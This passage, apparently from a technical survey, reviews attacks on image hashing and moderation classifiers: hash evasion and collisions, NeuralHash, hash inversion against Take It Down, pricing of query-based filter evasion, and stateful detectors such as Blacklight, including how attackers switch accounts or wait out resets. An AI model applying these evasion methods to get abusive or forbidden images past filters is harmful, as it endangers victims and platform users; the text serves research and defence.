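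|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 35.2% → 4.4% | 0% → 7.7% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% → 14.0% | 15.6% → 0% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% → 1.0% | 22.0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 73.1% → 5.9% | 0.5% → 23.6% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 16.6% → 0% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% → 12.0% | 2.3% → 0% | 0.1% → 3.9% | 0% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.3% | 5.7% |
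| C-PDQ | 94.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% |

The defense reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6 to 11.8 percent. Attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time at the smallest perturbation limit and 30.8 percent at the largest, where the images were also more visibly damaged. The defense made some hashes worse at ordinary image matching. SSCD, for instance, missed almost a quarter of harmlessly edited copies with the defense in place.

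C-PDNA and C-PDQ are neural hashes trained for provable robustness, so their results don't apply to PhotoDNA or PDQ. C-PDQ's perfect score is meaningless because the hash matched every pair of unrelated images before and after the defense.

Sun and colleagues also prove that no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 0.3 can evade a typical match. This guarantee covers future attacks too, but only for perturbations far smaller than those in their experiments.

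DualShield looks less useful for illegal images than for copyrighted ones, because a photographer can harden a picture before publishing it, which nobody can do for abuse images that offenders already hold. Without hardening, white-box attacks succeeded 43.8 percent of the time on average and black-box attacks 18.0 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for black-box attacks on the original hashes. Smoothing also needs the known image, and a platform usually holds only its hash, so the organisation that keeps the images would have to compute and share many noisy hashes for each one.

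### Collisions

Collisions can harm innocent people. An attacker could alter a popular joke picture until it matches a forbidden image, then send it to people who will share it. Many such pictures could also overwhelm a platform's reviewers. Prokos and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which an attacker makes an illegal image match a political picture and gets the illegal image added to the database. Anyone who later shares the political picture triggers a match.

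Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, used gradients to produce collisions and pointed out that an attacker may not need to know every part of the hash function. If the neural network at the start of the process gives two images the same output, every later step also gives them the same result.

Struppek and colleagues tested this kind of attack on NeuralHash, again using its weights. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for a database of forbidden images. They then altered each of 10,000 other photographs to make its hash match the closest one in that database, and succeeded 90.8 percent of the time. The average change, measured by L2 distance, was 29 times as large as for evasion, and most images had patches of colour that ranged from barely noticeable to conspicuous. The attacker could choose the easiest target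 for each photograph, so matching one particular image would probably be harder.

Prokos and colleagues tried to alter photographs so that their hashes matched those of particular targets. They ran PhotoDNA and PDQ on their own computers and used the hash distances to estimate gradients. In tests on 30 pairs of random photographs, they produced a match for all 30 with PDQ, in about three hours, and for 17 with PhotoDNA, in about four hours. Other settings raised the PhotoDNA rate to as much as 90 percent. The attacker needs the target's hash but not the target image.

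The PDQ result depends on the 90-bit threshold used for the attack. In the example shown, the image became much noisier as its hash approached the target's. It was already badly degraded at a distance of 38 bits, which is still too far to count as a match under the usual rule. With enough steps, the attack could make the PDQ hashes identical, but only by adding heavy visible noise. PhotoDNA did worse, because the altered image in its example stayed fairly clear even when its hash was far closer to the target's than the threshold required.

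In two later tests, collisions were much harder to produce under tighter limits. Madden and colleagues required hashes to agree on more than 90 percent of their bits, which for PDQ is slightly stricter than the 31-bit rule. Their attacks produced no collisions on any of the three hashes within 5,000 queries. They estimate that the earlier attacks took about 600,000 queries for PDQ and 2 million for PhotoDNA. Kazempourradi and colleagues produced PDQ collisions for only 6 percent of images, even when each pixel value could change by 16 steps.

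The same team had far more success against neural networks trained to detect copies. With a limit of 8 steps, they forged a match for 97 percent of images on SSCD and 100 percent on another leading model. These networks were also the best at recognising ordinary edited copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute both results to the way the similarity score changes smoothly as the pixels change. This helps the network tolerate edits but also gives an attacker a clear direction to follow.

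### Apple's plan to scan photographs

A platform that can read its users' uploads can hash them on its own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and the recipient can read the content. Client-side scanning works around this by having the user's device check the image before encrypting it.

In August 2021, Apple announced such a system for photographs being uploaded to its iCloud storage service. The device would compute each photograph's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted database, using a cryptographic protocol that hid the result from the user. Apple would learn about matches only after an account had accumulated enough of them. It could then decrypt small copies of the matching photographs for human reviewers.

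NeuralHash was already in Apple's software, and a developer soon extracted it and published the weights. Within days, other people had posted pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. Some had made them with gradient attacks, but others had found natural collisions by searching public collections of unaltered pictures (Bhatia and Meng, 2022, *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*).

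Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't final and that its servers would check every flagged photograph with a second, secret hash before any reviewer saw it. The second hash would probably have stopped most deliberate collisions, since an attacker couldn't test an image against it. It wouldn't have helped against evasion, because a photograph that failed to match on the device would never have reached the second check.

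Prokos and colleagues also object to relying on human review. A reviewer can stop a false report from reaching the police, but only after looking at a stranger's private photograph, which end-to-end encryption should prevent. Employees can also misuse such access. In 2019, US prosecutors charged former Twitter staff with spying on critics of the Saudi government.

Apple eventually abandoned the system and explained in August 2023 that it couldn't have built it "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Collisions were probably not the main reason. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024), critics worried most about who controlled the database, because a government could have pressed Apple or NCMEC to add hashes of other material.

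### Inversion and the hashes that victims submit

NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service for people who fear that someone will post a sexual image of them from before they were 18. The user selects the image, their device computes its PDQ hash, and only the hash leaves the device. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok check uploads against it. People submitted about 89,000 hashes in 2023. When Hawkes and colleagues examined the service, its website said that nobody could recreate an image from its hash.

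Hawkes and colleagues tested that claim by training a neural network to turn hashes back into pictures. An attacker using this method needs the stolen hash and a way to compute hashes of similar images for training. They used 1,000 celebrity portraits, and the training took 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015. The network then turned hashes of other portraits into faces with roughly the right hair, face shape and background. It worked best on PhotoDNA, which has the longest hash, and to some extent on PDQ and NeuralHash.

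The measured scores are less convincing than the reconstructed pictures. Hawkes and colleagues scored each reconstruction by hashing it and counting how many bits agreed with the original's hash. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes agreed on an average of 54.8 percent of bits when scored with PDQ and 65.6 percent when scored with a simpler hash. Two random hashes would agree on about half their bits, but Hawkes and colleagues say that even 50 percent agreement means the network has recovered half of the image's features.

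Other tests suggest that inversion depends on the attacker knowing what kind of image to expect. Madden and colleagues partially reconstructed celebrity faces from PhotoDNA hashes, but not well enough to recognise the person. On more varied photographs, their method failed for every hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a similar network on 100,000 product photographs. Its reconstructions from PDQ hashes matched the right image among 5,000 candidates in 0.2 percent of cases, ten times the rate expected by chance.

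An attacker can also learn something about an image from its hash without reconstructing the image. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess an image's subject from its NeuralHash, and it chose correctly among 85 categories 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for random guessing. A single guess is unreliable, but many hashes from the same person could reveal what sort of pictures they keep.

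The website's assurance was therefore too strong, but nobody in these studies recovered an intimate image or identified a person from a PDQ hash. The celebrity portraits were an easy case because they all show a face in a similar position. Images submitted to Take It Down are more varied, although an attacker would know roughly what they show. Hawkes and colleagues reasonably conclude that services should protect the hashes almost as carefully as the images. They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and received no reply.

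They also advise people to consider submitting a hash only if the image is already online or likely to appear soon. This advice has a serious drawback for someone whose blackmailer is threatening to publish a picture, because they need the platforms to have the hash before the picture appears. Publication seems a much greater danger to them than a blurred reconstruction by someone who has stolen the database.

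A safer service would avoid revealing the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues propose private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that would show platforms only the submitted hashes that match images they already store. They know of no existing version suited to comparing a few submitted hashes with billions of stored images. The basic protocol also finds only identical hashes, so it would need an extension to match hashes within PDQ's 31-bit tolerance.

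Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a simpler protection, a hash computed with a secret key. A network trained with the right key identified images at about 40 times the rate of chance, while one trained with the wrong key did no better than chance and produced only an average-looking picture. For Take It Down, every participating platform would need the key to check its own uploads, so a leak from any one could expose the hashes from all of them.

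## What a query-based attack costs

Researchers usually measure the resources a query-based attack needs by counting its queries. On a live service, an attacker may also have to pay for each query, wait for the answers, and obtain many accounts, some of which may be banned. In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017), Suya, Tian and colleagues gave fees and the risk of detection as reasons to send fewer queries. They pointed out that someone testing a spam filter has to send an email for every query.

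Few researchers have put a price on an attack since then. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour, according to a 2023 talk by Apruzzese and colleagues.

### Fees, time, accounts and penalties

Fees are the easiest cost to calculate. At an assumed price of $1.50 per thousand images, an attack with 50,000 queries costs $75 and one with 20 queries costs 3 cents. Time is a minor obstacle for attacks with a few thousand queries, which take at most a couple of hours given the usual response times of cloud services.

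Social networks don't charge for uploads, but they limit what each account can do. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 2023, X allowed 2,400 posts a day and Facebook accepted 1,000 photos in one album. An attacker who needs more has to wait or get more accounts by creating, buying or stealing them. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes well-funded attackers who control hijacked accounts and global botnets. Another account may cost these attackers almost nothing.

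Flagged queries use up accounts much faster. On Facebook, seven violations brought a one-day ban on posting and ten brought a 30-day ban, and further violations could end the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore price flagged queries separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the base cost of each query, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query.

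They counted both kinds of query in label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has no forbidden category, so they treated each photograph's correct class as forbidden. The table adds an illustrative price for each attack, assuming that queries cost $1.50 per thousand (c₀ = $0.0015) and that the operator bans a $1 account after ten flagged images (c_flagged = $0.10).

| Attack | Median distance reached | Total queries | Flagged queries | Query fees | Accounts | Total cost |
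|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | $14.60 | $497.50 | $512 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | $6.83 | $384.30 | $391 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | $4.31 | $152.80 | $157 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | $2.63 | $95.30 | $98 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | $5.39 | $178.90 | $184 |
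| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) | $0.49 | $24.40 | $25 |

Every attack had at least half of its queries flagged, and at these prices the accounts cost far more than the queries. RayS has one of the highest shares of flagged queries, but it is the cheapest attack because it sends so few queries overall. Like the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, it shifts pixels by equal amounts and improves the pattern by reversing the shifts in blocks of pixels.

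Few attackers would both pay fees and need many accounts. A customer of a moderation API can submit explicit images without penalty and pays only the fees, $5.39 for HopSkipJumpAttack or $0.49 for RayS. A social network user pays no fees but may need 179 accounts for HopSkipJumpAttack or 25 for RayS. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* argues that query counts measured in the laboratory may be too low for live services.

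### Finding the boundary with fewer flagged queries

Most label-only attacks repeatedly search for the decision boundary between the original image, which the filter flags, and an altered version, which it doesn't. Searching by bisection takes few queries, but the filter flags about half of them.

Debenedetti and colleagues recognised this as the egg-dropping problem, a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using a limited number of eggs. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs, it is faster to go up several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then use the second to test the floors above the last safe one, one by one.

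In the attack, the ground floor corresponds to the altered image, each floor above it to a small step towards the original, and a broken egg to a flagged query. Suppose there are 1,000 steps between the two images. The average costs below use the prices from the earlier example and assume the boundary is equally likely to be at any step.

| Search | Queries | Flagged queries | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
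| Bisection | About 10 | About 5 | $0.52 |
| One step at a time | Up to 1,000 | 1 | $0.85 |
| About 32 steps at a time, then one at a time | Up to about 63 | 2 | $0.25 |

The two-stage search is the cheapest of the three at these prices. If an account cost $100 instead of $1, searching one step at a time would be cheaper.

This trick helps with only some parts of an attack. HopSkipJumpAttack spends more than 90 percent of its queries on slightly altered copies of a boundary image, to estimate the direction across the boundary. About half of these copies will be flagged, and each answer gives one bit of information, so the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query. In contrast, searching for the boundary in 1,000 small steps locates it to within a thousandth of the search range, which gives about ten bits for a single flagged query. RayS benefits more from this search because it spends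 64 percent of its queries on measuring distances to the boundary.

Debenedetti and colleagues modified RayS to approach the boundary one step at a time and to stop each search once the distance had fallen by 10 percent. This reduced its flagged queries on ImageNet from 244 to about 103, which would lower the cost in the example from $25 to about $11. A two-stage version needed about 138 flagged queries, more than the first modification but fewer than the original RayS, and sent slightly fewer unflagged queries than the original.

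The results for L2 attacks are much less practical. A modified version of OPT, which estimates a gradient by measuring the distance to the boundary in many directions, needed 686 flagged queries, compared with 953 for HopSkipJumpAttack. But it sent roughly 1.7 million unflagged ones. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the attacker would spend about $2,500 to save $27 on accounts.

### A test on a commercial nudity detector

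Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content. They used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently marked as not safe for work. The detector rates images from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted an image as flagged if it was rated 4 or 5.

The original RayS reached a median L-infinity distance of 32 brightness steps with 172 flagged queries out of 225 in total. The modified version reached the same distance with 79 flagged queries out of 311. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook did, an attacker using the modified version would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

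This detector was much harder to fool than the laboratory models, probably because it accepts only whole-number brightness values. The perturbations were four times as large as in the ImageNet test and were visible, although the pictures were still explicit. The penalties were hypothetical, because the API's customers are expected to submit explicit images. The test therefore provides good evidence of how many queries would be flagged, but no evidence of how a social network would react to an attacker who kept opening new accounts.

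### When unflagged queries also cost something

Unflagged queries can be expensive in large numbers, although the modified attacks are designed as if they were nearly free. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives an example based on X's limits. The modified HopSkipJumpAttack sends about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts a day per account, the unflagged queries use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts.

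An attacker could avoid buying those 400 accounts by waiting for the daily limits to reset. With ten accounts in use at a time, a million posts would take about six weeks.

Salmani and colleagues designed a search that works for any ratio c of the cost of a flagged query to that of an unflagged one. It divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c rather than in half, and tests the dividing point. The shorter part is next to the altered image. In the example above, a flagged query costs $0.1015 in total and an unflagged one $0.0015, so c is about 68. With 1,000 steps to search, the first test is 15 steps from the altered image. If the service flags it, the boundary must be within those 15 steps. Otherwise, the attacker moves to the tested point and divides the remaining 985 steps in the same way.

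When c is 1, this is ordinary bisection. When c is at least as large as the number of steps, it becomes a search one step at a time. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere along the path and τ is the required precision, the expected cost is at most of the order

$$\frac{c\,\log(1/\tau)}{\log(c+1)}$$

The cost of bisection is of the order c log(1/τ), so the new search's advantage over it grows slowly as flagged queries become more expensive. In a test with c = 1,000, bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as the new search.

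In the 1,000-step example, the 1-to-c rule averages about $0.28, compared with $0.25 for the two-stage search and $0.52 for bisection. The rule isn't always the cheapest, but it is simple and works reasonably well at any ratio.

Salmani and colleagues also found a way to reduce flagged queries when estimating the direction across the boundary, which Debenedetti's group had considered hard. Their method moves the image off the boundary, slightly farther from the original and into the unflagged region, before making altered copies of it. Most copies then go unflagged, and the attacker gives more weight to the few that are flagged.

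Suppose the service flags 10 of 100 copies. The attacker averages the alterations, weighting flagged copies by 0.9 and unflagged ones by 0.1, with opposite signs. With c at 68, these 100 queries cost as much as 770 unflagged ones, compared with 3,450 if half were flagged. Moving further from the boundary saves more money but makes the estimate less accurate for the same number of queries. Salmani and colleagues calculate the best distance by assuming the boundary is nearly flat around the image.

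The benefit depends heavily on c. In one ImageNet test, c was 1,000, meaning a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and the total budget equaled the cost of 250 flagged queries. Combining the two methods reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's median L2 distance from 23.7 to 12.3. With c at 2 and a different budget, the distance fell from 2.24 to 2.13. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that c is between 1,000 and 10,000 on social networks, so the larger gains may be more relevant there.

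The published version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), reports an improvement of up to 40 percent. That figure is the reduction in perturbation size for the same total cost, not a reduction in the attacker's spending. The tests used laboratory models and assumed costs, so they show which algorithm works better on a given budget but not what an attack on a real platform would cost.

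### Choosing the easiest images

Average query counts can overstate how many queries an attacker needs if they don't care which images succeed. A spammer with 500 pictures may need only 50 of them to get through. *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, by Suya, Evans and Tian, calls this a batch attack. They tried to make a classifier label 500 small pictures of cats as ships and found that a few difficult images accounted for much of the query total.

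One attacker used the classifier's scores to choose the cat images that were closest to being classified as ships. Finding 50 adversarial examples this way took 3.7 percent as many queries as attacking images in random order, and 1.5 times as many as an attacker would have needed with perfect knowledge of which images were easiest to attack.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combined this idea with transfer attacks. The attacker first computes an adversarial example for every image on surrogate models, then tries each one once on the target, starting with the images easiest to attack on the surrogates. If too few succeed, the attacker uses the target's scores to pick the most promising failures and starts a query-based attack from those.

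| Target and goal | Examples wanted | Queries, easiest images first | Queries, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, any wrong label | 10 of 1,000 | 20 | 24,054 |
| Same | 100 of 1,000 | 826 | 251,917 |
| Ordinary ImageNet model, one chosen label | 1 of 100 | 28 | 15,046 |
| Same | 10 of 100 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

The largest savings in the table come mainly from trying every transfer before starting any long search, whereas the random-order attacker works on each image until it succeeds or reaches the query limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, trying the transfers in random order would have found ten examples in about 101 queries, so choosing the order saved another 80. On ImageNet, about 3 of the 100 examples transferred, and even trying them in random order would find the first in roughly 25 queries.

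Choosing easy images mattered more once the direct transfers had run out. At $1.50 per thousand queries, ten ImageNet examples would cost $118 in fees if the attacker started with the easiest images, compared with $429 in random order. But the attacker needs numerical scores to rank the failed transfers, and many moderation systems don't reveal them. Choosing easy images also doesn't help an attacker who needs to get one particular image past the filter.

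### Whether real attackers use these methods

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of adversarial examples in real attacks. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database contained more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave them access to the logs of its commercial detector, which uses several image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

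All 100 cases had simple explanations. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires a gradient or a long series of queries.

This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but it can't rule out more advanced ones. The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently classified as safe, so it could have missed the most successful attacks. Researchers also can't tell for certain from a finished page whether its author guessed or used an algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

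Other reviews have found little to contradict them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It points out that academics carried out some of these without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real attackers use gradients.

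Labour may be a large part of the explanation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature.

Query counts were also a poor measure of effort in a 2021 contest. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and ties went to the team with the fewest queries. Four teams evaded every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two winners relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and submitted their last entry after 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated most of its work.

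At $1.50 per thousand queries, the winners' 320 queries would have cost $0.48 and the fourth team's 9,982 about $15. An attacker who pays for labour would spend the extra $14.50 to save even an hour's work. The winners put in less work than the 42 days suggest, though, because they waited to see how their rivals did.

Large platforms also make query-based attacks harder than the cost formula implies. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defense against spam, which check in order for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious behaviour and forbidden content. The first layer blocks rapid repeated queries, so many attacks would never reach the image classifier. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same upload may also get different responses at different times, which hinders label-only attacks because they depend on consistent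 answers.

### When higher costs deter an attacker

Raising the cost of a query-based attack deters attackers if the attack then costs more than it is worth, or more than another way to achieve the same goal. If blurring a logo already evades the model, a higher price per query won't deter them. Query costs matter more once the operator has blocked such simple methods.

Higher fees are a poor deterrent because ordinary customers pay them too. To raise the fees for the L-infinity version of HopSkipJumpAttack from $5.39 to $100, the operator would have to charge about $28 per thousand images. A customer who checks a million images a month would then pay $28,000 instead of $1,500. To reach $100, the operator would have to charge about $305 per thousand images for RayS and $5 per image for the 20-query attacks on labelling services described earlier.

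Query limits affect ordinary users less, since few people upload thousands of pictures a day. A limit of 1,000 uploads a day would spread HopSkipJumpAttack's 3,591 queries over four days, which might matter to a spammer whose campaign lasts only a few hours. The same limit wouldn't hinder RayS. A business that checks large numbers of images would need an exception, which attackers could also try to obtain.

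Stricter penalties for flagged queries target attackers more precisely. If the operator banned accounts after two flagged images instead of ten, the cost of RayS in the example would rise from $25 to about $122. But classifiers also flag harmless images. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them and its mistakes were independent, a two-strike rule would ban about 26 percent of users who upload 100 harmless images, while a ten-strike rule would ban fewer than one in a million.

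Even a limit of ten strikes would be too low if strikes never expired, because more than half of users would reach it within 1,000 harmless uploads. In practice, false flags are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who often posts medical or beach photos might be flagged repeatedly, so strict rules would most affect people whose ordinary pictures resemble forbidden ones.

Making accounts harder to obtain would also raise the cost of an attack. If each account cost $10 instead of $1, RayS would cost about $244 under the original ten-strike rule. Identity checks could raise the price of an account, but they would inconvenience every new user and require some to give up their anonymity. They would do little against attackers who use stolen accounts.

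To reduce the burden on ordinary users, Facebook may lower an account's rate limit when its fake-account detector flags the account but the evidence is too weak to justify blocking it. A wrongly flagged user is then temporarily inconvenienced instead of banned, while an attacker needs more time or more accounts.

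## Detecting attacks from the similarity of successive queries

Rate limits and account penalties affect anyone who uploads a lot or posts forbidden pictures. Stateful detection targets query-based attacks more precisely by looking for long runs of near-copies of one input, which ordinary users rarely send. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer in L2 distance than random pairs of ordinary images.

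Most stateful detection systems handle a query in the same order, which Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, set out as a general design:

1. A feature extractor turns the query into a compact description.
2. The system compares this description with those of earlier queries in a query store, and adds it to the store.
3. A similarity measure gives the distance to the closest earlier queries.
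4. If the distance is below a threshold, the system records a query match.
5. The system acts on the match, usually by rejecting the query or banning the account.

The main differences between systems are in the feature extractor and in whether each account has its own store.

### The 2019 detector

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first system to detect adversarial-example attacks from the similarity of successive queries. They rejected plain L2 distance for comparing images because a slight rotation changes most of an image's pixels and would make a near-copy look unrelated. Storing every image would also take more space and put users' privacy at risk.

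They instead trained a neural network, the encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers. The training used pairs of images and minimised

$$\|e_i-e_p\|^2+\max\left(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\right)$$

where each e is the encoder's output for one image. The first term pulls together the outputs for an image and an edited copy of it. The second pushes apart the outputs for two different images until they are a distance m from each other.

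For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the same account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator bans the account, perhaps after a delay so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. The threshold was low enough that only 0.1 percent of the training images would be flagged if someone sent them all in random order. Comparing each query with more of its predecessors allows a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms, but this benefit levelled off at about 50.

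In tests on CIFAR-10, the label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 matches. Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and caused 288. Both attacks caused about one match for every 51 queries, so accounts lasted barely longer than the minimum of 50. Both still succeeded every time, so the detector's value depends on the price of an account. At the prices used in the previous section, Boundary Attack would cost $22 in fees and $288 in accounts.

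An attacker with only one account could avoid a ban by waiting for old queries to expire, or by pushing them out of the history with unrelated images. The best attack Chen and colleagues found disguises its queries but still caused 97 matches. If the operator kept queries for 100 hours, the attacker would spend more than a year waiting for them to expire. If the operator instead kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker would need about 970,000 queries, which would cost roughly $1,500. The operator would need little storage, since even a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill only 5.5 GB.

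### Switching accounts

Few attackers would go to that trouble if they could open another account. Li and colleagues describe an attack that needs 328 queries. The attacker switches to a new account after each ban, so the detector rejects only 6 queries and the model answers the other 322. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, attackers who switched accounts succeeded exactly as often as they did with no detector.

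An attacker who has worked out the limit can avoid even those six rejections by sending 30 queries from each account. The same attack would then take 11 accounts and never cause a match.

Feng and colleagues found that more recent attacks need very few accounts. Against the 2019 detector, Square Attack used an average of 2 accounts, a label-only attack called SurFree used 3, and HopSkipJumpAttack used 21. These figures include one account for testing how the detector responds. Boundary Attack used 14 instead of 288, largely because this version accepted any wrong label. At $1 an account, each of these attacks would cost $21 or less on average.

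The obvious remedy is to compare queries from all accounts, but the 2019 detector is too slow for that because it compares each query with every stored one. With a million small images stored, Li and colleagues measured a delay of 12 seconds per query, compared with 0.05 seconds to classify the image.

### Blacklight

Blacklight uses one store for all accounts and a fingerprint that is quick to look up. It processes an image as follows:

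1. It adds a secret random number, the salt, to each pixel value, wrapping around at 255. It then sorts the results into bins 50 steps wide, which hides most small changes. The salt makes it harder for an attacker to work out where the bins begin and end.
2. It lays the binned values out in one long row and moves a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values, or 50 for larger images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows.
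3. It computes a cryptographic hash of each window, so two windows have the same hash only if all their bins agree.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint. Hash values are effectively random, so this amounts to a random sample of the windows, but near-copies give nearly the same sample.
5. It looks up those hashes in the store. If any earlier query shares more than 25 of them, Blacklight rejects the new one. Otherwise, the model classifies the original image.

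A toy version uses eight pixel values, windows of three and fingerprints of three hashes. The pixel values are 12, 130, 78, 201, 55, 160, 99 and 57, and the salt is 30, 10, 45, 20, 80, 5, 60 and 90. Adding each salt value to its pixel value gives 42, 140, 123, 221, 135, 165, 159 and 147, which fall into bins 0, 2, 2, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 2. If an attacker then brightens every pixel by 3, only the last sum changes bins, as it rises from 147 to 150. The hashes in the table are invented.

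| Query | Bins | Windows | Hashes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 02242332 | 022, 224, 242, 423, 233, 332 | 41, 87, 15, 93, 68, 72 | 93, 87, 72 |
| Brightened copy | 02242333 | 022, 224, 242, 423, 233, 333 | 41, 87, 15, 93, 68, 29 | 93, 87, 68 |
| Unrelated image | 41103204 | 411, 110, 103, 032, 320, 204 | 56, 22, 81, 37, 90, 64 | 90, 81, 64 |

The brightened copy shares two of its three hashes with the original, so Blacklight rejects it. The unrelated image shares none.

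Perceptual hashes tolerate too much editing to be a good substitute here. When Li and colleagues tried one called dhash, it wrongly matched more than 10 percent of ordinary Flickr photographs and 67 percent of video frames.

They tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image datasets, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Attack | Access | Success without Blacklight | Average queries until first match | Share of queries matched |
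|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% | 2 | 99.4% |
| ECO | Scores | 93% | 2 | 99.6% |
| NES, label-only version | Label | 20% | 2 | 98.2% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 74% | 42 | 95.1% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Label | 99% | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | Label | 100% | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | Label | 100% | 7 | 97.6% |
| Policy-Driven | Label | 100% | 8 | 99.1% |

When Blacklight rejected every query it matched to an earlier one, no attack succeeded on any of the four datasets. On the three datasets of smaller images, it matched only about 64 percent of Boundary Attack's queries, but rejecting those still stopped the attack, even with a limit of a million queries.

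A version for text replaces each word with a list of numbers before binning. It stopped TextFooler and two other attacks on film reviews, matching at least 99.7 percent of their queries and wrongly rejecting 0.49 percent of ordinary ones.

The 0 percent success rates apply to attackers who keep running the same algorithm after Blacklight rejects their queries. Feng and colleagues later defeated Blacklight with attacks that adjust to its rejections.

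### Resets and running costs

Blacklight can't keep fingerprints forever. A million of them take about 2 GB, so a platform with 300 million daily uploads would add roughly 600 GB a day. Li and colleagues assume that the operator deletes all stored fingerprints every day or two.

An attacker can exploit this by stopping after each rejection and resuming when the store is empty. With daily resets, the fastest attack tested this way, HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10, would take 1,092 days. The attack normally needs about 1,200 queries, so this is about one useful query a day. The protection weakens as attacks need fewer queries. At the same pace, the 20-query attacks on labelling services described earlier would take about three weeks.

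Blacklight adds little delay on small images. On an ordinary CPU, checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify it, and the checking time didn't grow as the number of stored queries rose to a million. ImageNet photographs have many more windows, and checking each photograph took 20 milliseconds even on a GPU.

### PIHA

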